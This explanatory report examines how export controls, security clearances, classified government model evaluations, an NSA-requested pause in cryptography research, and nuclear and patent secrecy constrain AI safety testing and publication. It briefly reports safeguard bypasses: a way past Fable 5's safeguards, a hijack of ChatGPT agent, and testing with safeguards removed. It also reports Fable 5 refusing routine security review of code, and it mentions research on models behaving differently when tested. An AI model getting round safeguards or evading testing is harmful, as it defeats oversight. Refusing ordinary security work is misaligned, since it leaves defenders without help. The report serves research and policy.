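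Britain relies more on vetting people before they arrive. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), the Foreign Office checks many foreign postgraduate students and researchers in subjects, including AI and microbiology, that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or advanced military technology. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allied countries are exempt. A Brazilian researcher taking a university post covered by the scheme would need a certificate before applying for a visa. Certificates can take several weeks, and each applies to particular research at a particular institution. A university that moves a researcher from interpretability to biological testing should therefore check whether the old certificate still applies.

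Holders of an ATAS certificate still need to check whether they need an export licence before they send controlled files abroad. American export rules can also apply to material after it reaches Britain. A London group that receives a controlled answer key from Boston may need American permission to share it with a colleague from a third country.

### Four ways to run the test

An American team that expects to handle controlled information can apply for a licence, restrict the work, rely on published material or leave the sensitive part to a government.

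| Option | Time | Staffing | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply for a licence | A month or more for the first authorisation | Approved foreign colleagues can take part | Only approved recipients see the controlled material |
| Use only US citizens | No wait for a licence | Excludes foreign experts and some people the law would allow | Foreign specialists cannot check the details |
| Use only published material | No wait, but the team must document its sources | Anyone can join | The team can share the test freely |
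| Test inside government | Depends on the agency's capacity | Depends on government staff; outsiders may need clearance | Outsiders see what the agency chooses to release |

Even a month is a long wait, because AI companies often want an evaluation finished within weeks. Both American agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named foreign parties, so the delay matters most for a group's first test or a new recruit. A nonprofit that expects regular testing contracts should apply before it has a deadline.

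Limiting the team to citizens goes further than export law requires, because the deemed-export rule does not apply to permanent residents or to refugees and others with protected status. An employer that rejects these people because they are not citizens may also break American law against discrimination in hiring. Even a team that includes them loses other foreign experts, and the field has few experts.

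Building a test only from published material lets the most people take part, but it may make the test too easy because it leaves out the unpublished know-how that an attacker would find hardest to get. Evaluators can partly compensate by using harmless organisms as stand-ins. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, evaluators already ask models to engineer such organisms to see how inventive the models are. Even if the test contains only published material, the model's answers might include controlled information, so someone who may lawfully see that information should read them first.

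Government testing gives evaluators access to experts and secret information that a nonprofit cannot obtain. Its main drawback is a loss of independence. If US CAISI reports that a model is safe and keeps the evidence secret, outside scientists cannot check the finding.

A team can use different options for different parts of a project. In the Boston example, the biologist could keep the answer key and the raw outputs in a restricted folder, the statistician could work on the marks, and the nonprofit could seek a licence only for the items that the British red-teamer is not otherwise allowed to see. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use to separate work in this way. The plans combine logs of who used a model with staff screening, training and regular audits.

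### Proposed changes and the case for the present rules

Bloomfield and colleagues want both agencies to publish guidance on evaluations, explaining which licences to use, promising faster decisions with fixed response times, and confirming that honest testing does not count as assisting a weapons programme. They also propose an exception to each set of regulations so that approved organisations could work with foreign specialists without separate licences. The agencies could limit the exceptions to people from low-risk countries and require staff screening, records and audits.

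OpenAI's chief global affairs officer made a similar request in a letter to the White House science office (Lehane, 2025). He proposed that the agencies issue general authorisations for safety work with vetted staff on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or confirm that companies don't need them. The letter is evidence that a large developer finds the rules a burden. But it is also a lobbying document with requests for many other kinds of regulatory relief, and it includes no figure for how many tests the rules have delayed.

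There is a reasonable case for leaving the regulations alone. The information is dangerous whether it comes from a safety test or a weapons laboratory, and an exception would depend on officials being able to tell honest evaluators from people who falsely claim to be evaluators. Most allied experts can already receive most dual-use biological technology without a licence, and multi-year authorisations exist for many of the rest. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a developer may be responsible if its public model gives controlled information to foreigners, which is a reason to test for such information before release. They do not name any test that a company abandoned because of the rules, or any evaluator whom the government punished.

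Some biosecurity specialists want more export controls. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Commerce Department can restrict access to dangerous information faster than Congress or the courts. Dress (2025) reported in *US Commerce hears export control pitch on cloud labs amid AI-biotech fears* that a researcher urged a Commerce advisory committee to consider controls on robotics and on cloud laboratories, where customers run experiments remotely.

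These arguments are stronger against a broad exemption than against guidance. Officials could confirm that a good-faith test is lawful without letting anyone share more technology, and this would most help evaluators who have no export lawyer. An exception to the arms regulations would need stronger evidence, because it would let people share the most sensitive information.

Guidance may still be slow. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) described the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule on chips in November 2026, but the rule's summary does not mention safety testing. A team can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a particular transfer needs a licence or is likely to get one, but the opinion does not commit BIS to granting the licence.

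## Security clearances and classified model evaluations

A team that leaves the sensitive part of a test to a government gives up control over who can take part. Governments hold classified information (information formally marked secret) about real weapons and attackers. They show it only to people who need it for their work and have a security clearance, meaning a government has vetted them and decided they may see secrets of a given level.

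### Who can get a clearance, and how long it takes

To get an American security clearance, researchers need a government agency or an approved contractor to sponsor them for particular work, and with rare exceptions they must be US citizens. If the hypothetical Boston team moved its biological test into a classified laboratory, the American biologist could seek a clearance, but the British red-teamer and the Brazilian statistician normally could not. This would be true even if they had permanent residence, which would exempt them from the deemed-export rule.

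Applicants answer a long questionnaire about their foreign contacts, finances, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers, and officials then decide whether to grant the clearance, a stage called adjudication. In 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most of the investigating, told an industry committee the average wait for contractors' staff seeking a first clearance, ClearanceJobs reported.

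| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, reports shorter times. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 60 days for investigations at the level that includes Top Secret and 40 days at the level that includes Secret. These figures exclude the slowest 10% of cases and all adjudication, so a laboratory should plan around the longer averages. The wait may also grow, since the number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

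The council estimates that about 80% of people being vetted start work early on a preliminary decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data, and those who start early can't necessarily read classified files. People who already hold a clearance have a much shorter wait. The Department of War takes about two days to accept someone vetted by another part of the government, although an unresolved query can block the move. An agency that needs evaluators quickly therefore has a strong reason to choose former intelligence staff or defence contractors over a university's alignment researchers.

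British vetting depends more on residence than on citizenship, though departments reserve some posts for British nationals. Security Check clearance, which covers regular access to secret material, normally requires five years' residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, which covers frequent access to top secret material, normally requires ten. The National Audit Office found in January 2023 that the government's vetting agency was missing its targets of 25 days for a Security Check and 95 days for routine Developed Vetting. Those figures are too old to plan by, but applicants can ask the sponsoring department about the current wait.

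In its job advertisements, UK AISI has required a basic identity and criminal record check for every post and strongly preferred people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. It has asked for higher clearance only in some roles. A foreign researcher who recently moved to London may therefore be able to work there, but not on every project.

### What a cleared researcher signs

Before seeing classified information, an American researcher signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement with no end date. Signatories promise not to disclose classified information to anyone who isn't authorized to receive it. If unsure whether something is classified, they must ask an official before disclosing it.

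People who work with the most sensitive intelligence sign a further agreement, Form 4414, which gives them a lasting duty to submit for review any writing, even fiction, that contains or purports to contain such intelligence or describes activities related to it. The agency has up to 30 working days to reply. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a similar agreement between the CIA and an officer, Frank Snepp. Snepp had to hand over his earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information.

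The duty to send drafts to the government for review is a form of publication approval that follows the person instead of the project. A university that signs a defence contract with an approval clause is usually free of the clause when the contract ends. A researcher who spends two years on secret tests of models' hacking abilities and then joins a philanthropically funded laboratory may still have to submit drafts on that subject, and the new employer cannot negotiate an exemption. Co-authors without a clearance also have to wait for the review.

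The agreement can also affect what researchers say when they are not trying to reveal anything secret. For example, a former government evaluator may know from classified tests that a model can carry out a certain attack. If someone publicly claims that no model can yet do so, the evaluator cannot correct the claim or explain a refusal to endorse it.

In Britain the main duty of secrecy comes from the Official Secrets Act 1989, which binds civil servants and government contractors whether or not they sign anything. Members of the security and intelligence services, and others whom a minister formally notifies, commit an offence if they disclose any information about security or intelligence that they obtained through their work. For most other officials and contractors, prosecutors must show that the disclosure was damaging. Civil servants, including UK AISI's staff, must also get clearance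 before publishing anything that draws on official information or experience.

### How the American government tests models

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let what is now US CAISI test their models before release. In May 2026 the centre also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements also support work in classified environments and cover tests after release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

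Developers often give evaluators versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, because a refusal is little evidence of what a model can do. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may lack the knowledge, or it may only be following its training, in which case an attacker who got past the safeguards could obtain the explanation. Outside researchers rarely receive these less restricted versions.

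Staff at a standards agency know how to measure a model, but they may not know which information would most help a weapons programme. US CAISI gets that knowledge through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members of November 2024, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part. They jointly design tests on subjects from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities, and run exercises in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model.

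The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre's remit is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. President Trump put other agencies in charge of classified tests of models' hacking skills.

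### The secret framework of August 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days from 2 June to set up a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. They were to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, among others. After consultation, the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

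The order describes how a developer would use the system:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model in development counts as covered.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms protect the model.
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners who will get early access.

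Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this system as a compulsory licence for new models. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order gives researchers no right to see them. The 30-day limit also leaves newcomers little time to get a clearance. A researcher who began the Top Secret clearance process on the first day would, on average, get a decision about seven months after the test ended.

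*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in early August. Administration officials discussed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but announced no agreements and did not disclose how they would judge models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The article also warned that federal leverage could turn the voluntary review into an industry standard in practice. Developers would then have to plan around a threshold that is not public.

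The standards are classified, and the White House also withheld the framework itself. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Protect Democracy, an American group that campaigns against authoritarian government, had already sued for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon released 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

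The White House replied that tests related to national security could contain classified information. An official added that the government would not necessarily publicize unclassified material either, TechRadar reported. The second point is harder to defend, because the usual reason for secrecy is harm to national security, and officials had not classified this material.

### How many evaluations reached the public

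NIST's list of the centre's publications and its separate announcements show seven public evaluation reports from November 2024 to July 2026.

| Date | Model | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with UK AISI | United States |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1, with UK AISI | United States |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China |
| November 2025 (date of test) | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
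| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | China |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3, with UK AISI | China |

The centre had published five of these reports when it announced its total of more than 40 evaluations, or about one report for every eight evaluations. The ratio is rough because the first DeepSeek report covered several models and NIST did not say whether the total included Chinese models. If the total covers only tests under agreements with American companies, the centre had published two reports on those tests, both from 2024.

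Companies sometimes describe these tests publicly. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that US CAISI had found a way to hijack its ChatGPT agent and that the company had fixed the flaws within one business day. Such accounts are useful, but the company decides which findings to mention.

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told US CAISI to stop publishing its findings. According to Gizmodo's summary, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An article in Tech Policy Press called this censorship of a civilian science agency. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected more mildly in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the centre publish as far as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese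 models.

The centre published its GLM-5.2 findings on 17 July (NIST, 2026) and its Kimi K3 findings six days later. Either the instruction did not cover Chinese models or officials relaxed it. The centre can download such models when their developers release the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so it does not need a company's cooperation.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the centre can disclose. It is 21 pages long, describes each test, the hardware and the model's settings, and compares the Chinese model with American ones. On ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. The report therefore makes public some of the American government's view of American models' hacking skills, although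 its subject is a Chinese competitor.

The omissions mostly concern weapons. The centre lists chemical and biological capabilities among its national security tests (NIST, 2026), but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on chemical weapons. In biology, it shows how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, and that it refused less often than American models. It does not show whether the answers were correct, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether GLM-5.2 would help someone make a pathogen.

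The centre also keeps some of its tests private, including 30 malicious hacking requests and the biology questions. It switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the capability scores, such as filters on requests and answers, but did not remove the models' trained tendency to refuse. The published comparison may therefore understate what a version without any safeguards could do, and the centre has said that developers supply such versions.

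### What the British institute publishes and withholds

UK AISI partners with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. When UK AISI set out its approach to evaluations in February 2024, it said it would publish some results but leave out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also said it would keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests.

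The institute's first published results, in May 2024, identified five models by colour instead of name. Readers could see that some models answered expert chemistry questions well, but not which companies had developed them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models and mostly described trends across the industry. The institute has also published results for named models, including two American models it tested with its US counterpart in 2024.

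*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows what the institute will disclose about a dangerous skill. It describes an attack on a simulated company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of 10 attempts. The most capable American models, which the report does not name, reached step 28.5 on average.

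The institutes also disclosed the limits of their evaluation. The simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean that the model could break into a well-defended company. The institutes also based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. Disclosing these limits helped readers judge the finding and gave attackers nothing useful.

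### A public result from nuclear secrets

American law treats much information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it is created, so an AI company cannot simply hire a physicist to write a realistic test. In 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. In a secure setting, NNSA experts tested whether Claude models could give dangerous help.

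The two organisations then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones, which Anthropic could use outside that setting. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about power stations, medicine or arms control, and wrote the list so that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to see it. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. The NNSA checked the results against its own judgement, and Anthropic revised the classifier.

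Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier was about 96% accurate in early tests, catching roughly 95% of the worrying prompts with no false alarms. Anthropic was already using it on real conversations with Claude, and said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Readers without access to nuclear secrets could learn how the partners built the safeguard and roughly how well it worked. But they couldn't check whether the list contained the right signs, and a test on artificial prompts is weaker evidence of how the safeguard would handle a determined proliferator who avoids obvious words. Both partners also gained from announcing the filter, because Anthropic wanted one that worked and the NNSA wanted fewer people to get nuclear help from chatbots. A finding that a popular model had given useful help to a weapons designer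 would have been much harder to release.

### The dispute over secrecy

A realistic test often has to draw on secrets. Agencies know which technical problems have held up real weapons programmes and how foreign hackers work, and a test that uses this knowledge can reveal it. A list of 50 questions about nuclear weapons would show a hostile government which details American experts consider important. That risk is a strong reason to hide the questions but a weak reason to hide the programme's rules or the names of participating companies.

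Test questions can sometimes be kept private without being classified. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale withholds the data but reported that about 30 leading models were right roughly half the time and that the best reached about 67%. It also reported that models mostly answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

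Officials also need the companies' trust, because developers hand over unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if the government published embarrassing results or leaked commercial secrets. But companies have the most reason to object to publishing bad results, which are the ones the public most needs to see. The two joint reports of 2024 show that American developers can tolerate some publication. Delaying publication until the model's release would protect most commercial secrets without hiding the results permanently.

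Withholding instructions for attackers is less disputed. A full record of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack, and almost nobody argues for publishing one before the flaw is fixed. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports include many scores and error margins but no working attack.

Critics reply that outsiders can't replicate a secret test, and in the NSA's case they don't know the threshold either. Evaluators can reduce the problem by running public benchmarks alongside secret ones. For example, the July reports put GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score at 21.4% and then at 24%. Because the benchmark is public, anyone with enough computing power can investigate the difference. Cleared scientists at another agency could repeat the classified tests, though their conclusions might stay secret too.

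A related worry is that nobody outside government checks the verdict. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the records case, told Marcus that secret criteria also make corruption and avoidable mistakes more likely.

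The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. NIST would also publish the criteria for trusted partners. The arrangement would probably catch technical errors without revealing secrets. It would protect less against political pressure, because the centres work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA.

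Clearance rules also shut out most foreign experts. Governments can recover some of that expertise by testing together, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3, but only from experts whom one of them will clear. A Brazilian or Indian specialist without clearance can contribute to a public benchmark but will not learn whether the classified test missed something they would have noticed.

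## Restrictions that reach research the government did not fund

A researcher who refuses government money avoids the terms of the award but is still subject to the state's legal powers over nuclear secrets, patents and exports. Officials can also ask for restraint without using any legal power. In the autumn of 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked leading AI companies to pause research they were funding themselves.

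### The pause in cryptography research

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages, passwords and payments secure. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption used online while testing unreleased models. The companies test their models' code-breaking skills before release to learn what the models can do, so this work was a dangerous-capability evaluation as well as mathematics. They said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

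The companies told the government what they had found and consulted it about what to disclose and when. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios) that these private conversations had been going on since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

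Accounts differ on who then stopped. The most detailed account is a Reuters report reprinted by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which also summarises earlier stories in The Information and The New York Times.

| Date in 2026 | Account | Who paused |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | The Information | OpenAI |
| 3 December | The New York Times | OpenAI and Anthropic, at the NSA's request |
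| 5 December | Joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI | No mention of a pause; the companies had restricted access to the findings |
| 6 December | VandeHei, for Axios | The administration asked the companies to pause; unclear whether all did |
| 7 December | Reuters, in Geo News | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, at the NSA's request |

Reuters relied on two anonymous sources, who said that Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November. One of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to the joint statement. In that statement, Google and Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied a pause. They are also withholding their exact discovery timelines, so outsiders can't check the dates. The NSA probably made the request and some work probably stopped, but it is unclear how much stopped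 at each company.

The same two people told Reuters, which Geo News cites, that the NSA was considering stricter rules. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography research, the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in codes. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The government often requires clearances for sensitive work that it commissions, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

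Some foreign researchers would be among the most affected. American AI companies employ experts from many countries, and would have to seek exemptions or give the work to American staff. One of the anonymous sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results if the government classified that work.

On a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role, calling code-breaking a special case because the state has such a strong interest in it. There is good reason to keep a specific attack secret for a while, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their systems to the newer standards until the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer.

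Stopping the search for weaknesses is harder to justify. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of the sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause could use up most of the warning that American defenders would otherwise have had. The companies similarly argued in their statement that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

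None of these accounts identifies a law that required the companies to pause. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, instead appealed to the companies' promises to act responsibly. Clayton was referring to the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six American companies signed on 29 September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A company may still find it hard to refuse. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compared the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime, though he approved of its handling of the encryption problem.

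There is no report that the NSA asked universities or donor-funded nonprofits to pause. But outside teams need a company's permission to test its unreleased models for code-breaking skills, so a pause at the company could end their work too.

### The NSA and academic cryptographers

The NSA had tried to restrain cryptography research before. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes in secret. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Academic interest then grew quickly.

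In 1977 NSA officials visited NSF and suggested that only the NSA had authority to fund cryptography research. NSF found no law to support this, but agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical merits of grant proposals. That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that its publications and conferences on cryptography might break the arms export rules. He wrote as a member of the institute and did not mention the NSA, which denied having prompted the letter.

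Stanford's lawyers took the threat seriously. At a Cornell conference that October, Hellman presented two papers that graduate students had planned to give, because the university could more easily defend a tenured professor. The students stood beside him on the stage, and nobody was prosecuted.

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get a licence before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. That year the government also imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The government withdrew both orders after public protests.

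The NSA could also restrict research by funding it. In 1980 NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA code, that the NSA wanted to pay for part of a project he had asked NSF to fund. Adleman objected because he feared the NSA would use its money to control publication.

Bobby Ray Inman, then the NSA's director, wanted an agreement with the universities. The American Council on Education convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, with members from the main mathematical and computing societies. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial instead of a new law:

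1. The NSA would announce which kinds of cryptography paper it wanted to see.
2. Authors could send it their manuscripts before publication.
3. The agency would reply promptly and explain any request for changes as far as secrecy allowed.
4. An author who disagreed could ask an advisory committee for its opinion, but remained free to publish.

This was publication review, because the author still made the final decision on whether to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented and argued against any restraint on cryptography research outside government.

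Researchers sent papers to the NSA during the 1980s, and the agency asked for changes to only a few. The arrangement seems to have gradually lapsed without a formal end. Its weakness became obvious in 1989, when the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood beside Hellman at Cornell. Xerox agreed, but someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

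The voluntary system worked tolerably well while the NSA asked for little, but it could not keep a result secret once someone outside the arrangement had it. In 2026 the NSA reportedly went further and asked companies to stop the research itself. This request may also be more likely to succeed, at least for a few months, because the recent discoveries came from unreleased models that only a few companies control, while mathematicians in 1981 could work almost anywhere with a pencil and a modest computer.

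### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, gives the American government its broadest power over private research. It covers "restricted data", which means all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to generate energy, except for data the government has declassified. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because, on the government's reading, the restriction applies as soon as the information exists, even if a private citizen worked it out independently.

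The government tested this reading in 1979 against The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had used public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants to write an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent material to the Energy Department for an accuracy check. Officials replied that the material contained restricted data, and the government sued when the editors refused to remove it.

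In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred The Progressive from publishing the article. He accepted that it was not a recipe for a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country to build one sooner. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The Progressive published the article in November. No appeal court ruled on whether the government could restrict facts that a citizen had put together from public sources.

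The question matters to anyone who tests AI models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, because a model can combine scattered public facts, as Morland did, into an explanation that officials consider secret. If a donor-funded team published such an explanation, the government could seek a court order to stop it, and could prosecute if the team meant to harm the United States or had reason to believe that publication would. A paper that reported only the model's overall score would carry much less risk. The Atomic Energy Act does not cover a paper on deceptive models, cyberattacks or biological weapons unless it also contains nuclear data.

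Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, though they think Congress would have to pass new legislation. They recall that the physicist Leo Szilard and others began to withhold papers before the government required it. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a mistake when they measured graphite themselves, so they turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. This is a strong example of useful secrecy, but it depended on that mistake. Withholding an AI result would not keep it from a rival who ran the same experiment correctly.

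### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must issue an order that keeps the application secret, withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to publish the invention. The order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. The inventor may claim compensation, but breaking the order can bring a fine of $10,000 and two years in prison. More than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time in recent years. Economists have studied how earlier wartime orders affected innovation.

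The act applies to private inventions as well as those the government paid for. In January 1987 three Israeli researchers, Adi Shamir, Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige, received an order under it after applying for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a secret. They had already described the method at conferences. The order, which the US Army had requested, required them to warn Americans who knew of the work not to disclose it. Officials soon withdrew the order after protests, reportedly with help from the NSA.

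A safety researcher can avoid this power by not applying for a patent. The risk is greatest at universities whose technology office routinely files an application before a paper appears. For example, if a team designs a chip to monitor what an AI system is computing, an order on its patent application might also stop its conference paper. The government cannot use the act against a paper whose authors never seek a patent, such as a study showing that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

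In Britain, the Patents Act 1977 similarly lets the patent office forbid an applicant from publishing information that might harm national security, whoever funded the work.

### The export order of June 2026

The most recent use of legal power against privately funded AI work was a Commerce Department order on 12 June 2026. It required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers.

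Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company believed officials were reacting to a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Reuters obtained the letter and reported a broader concern that Chinese and Russian military intelligence might exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Both explanations could be true, since a way past the safeguards would make a model more useful to a foreign spy.

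The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that act, Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security said it was unprecedented for an order to cover every foreigner in the world.

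Commerce lifted the restriction on 30 June. It confirmed in a letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share the models, including with foreign nationals in the United States. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The word here had more to do with national policy than with the research field of that name.

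Safety research helped to set off the export order. Elly Rostoum, in an opinion piece for the think tank CEPA, described a paper in which researchers gave Fable 5 code with known and deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but helped when they asked it to fix the code. Anthropic showed the paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the order harmed American cybersecurity because defenders ask for such repairs every day. Anthropic chose the reviewer and had an interest in her answer, but her objection is sound unless officials had evidence of something more dangerous, and they have not published any.

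The order took away the models that some papers were about, though it did not forbid anyone to publish. An independent group halfway through an experiment on Fable 5 would have had to wait 18 days without knowing whether access would return, and nobody outside could have repeated its results in the meantime. A group with only private money would have lost access just as one with a government grant would.

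The fundamental research exemption would usually keep the paper outside the dual-use export rules, but it does not help a researcher who needs to run the model.

### What the First Amendment protects

American courts are most suspicious of restrictions that stop speech before it happens, which lawyers call prior restraints. According to Mark and Scher, if the government tried to stop an independent researcher from publishing by classifying AI research, it would probably have to show that the paper posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Their warning carries some weight because they favour some restrictions on AI research. A paper on the causes of deception in language models seems very unlikely to meet this test, though one with a working method for making a pandemic virus might.

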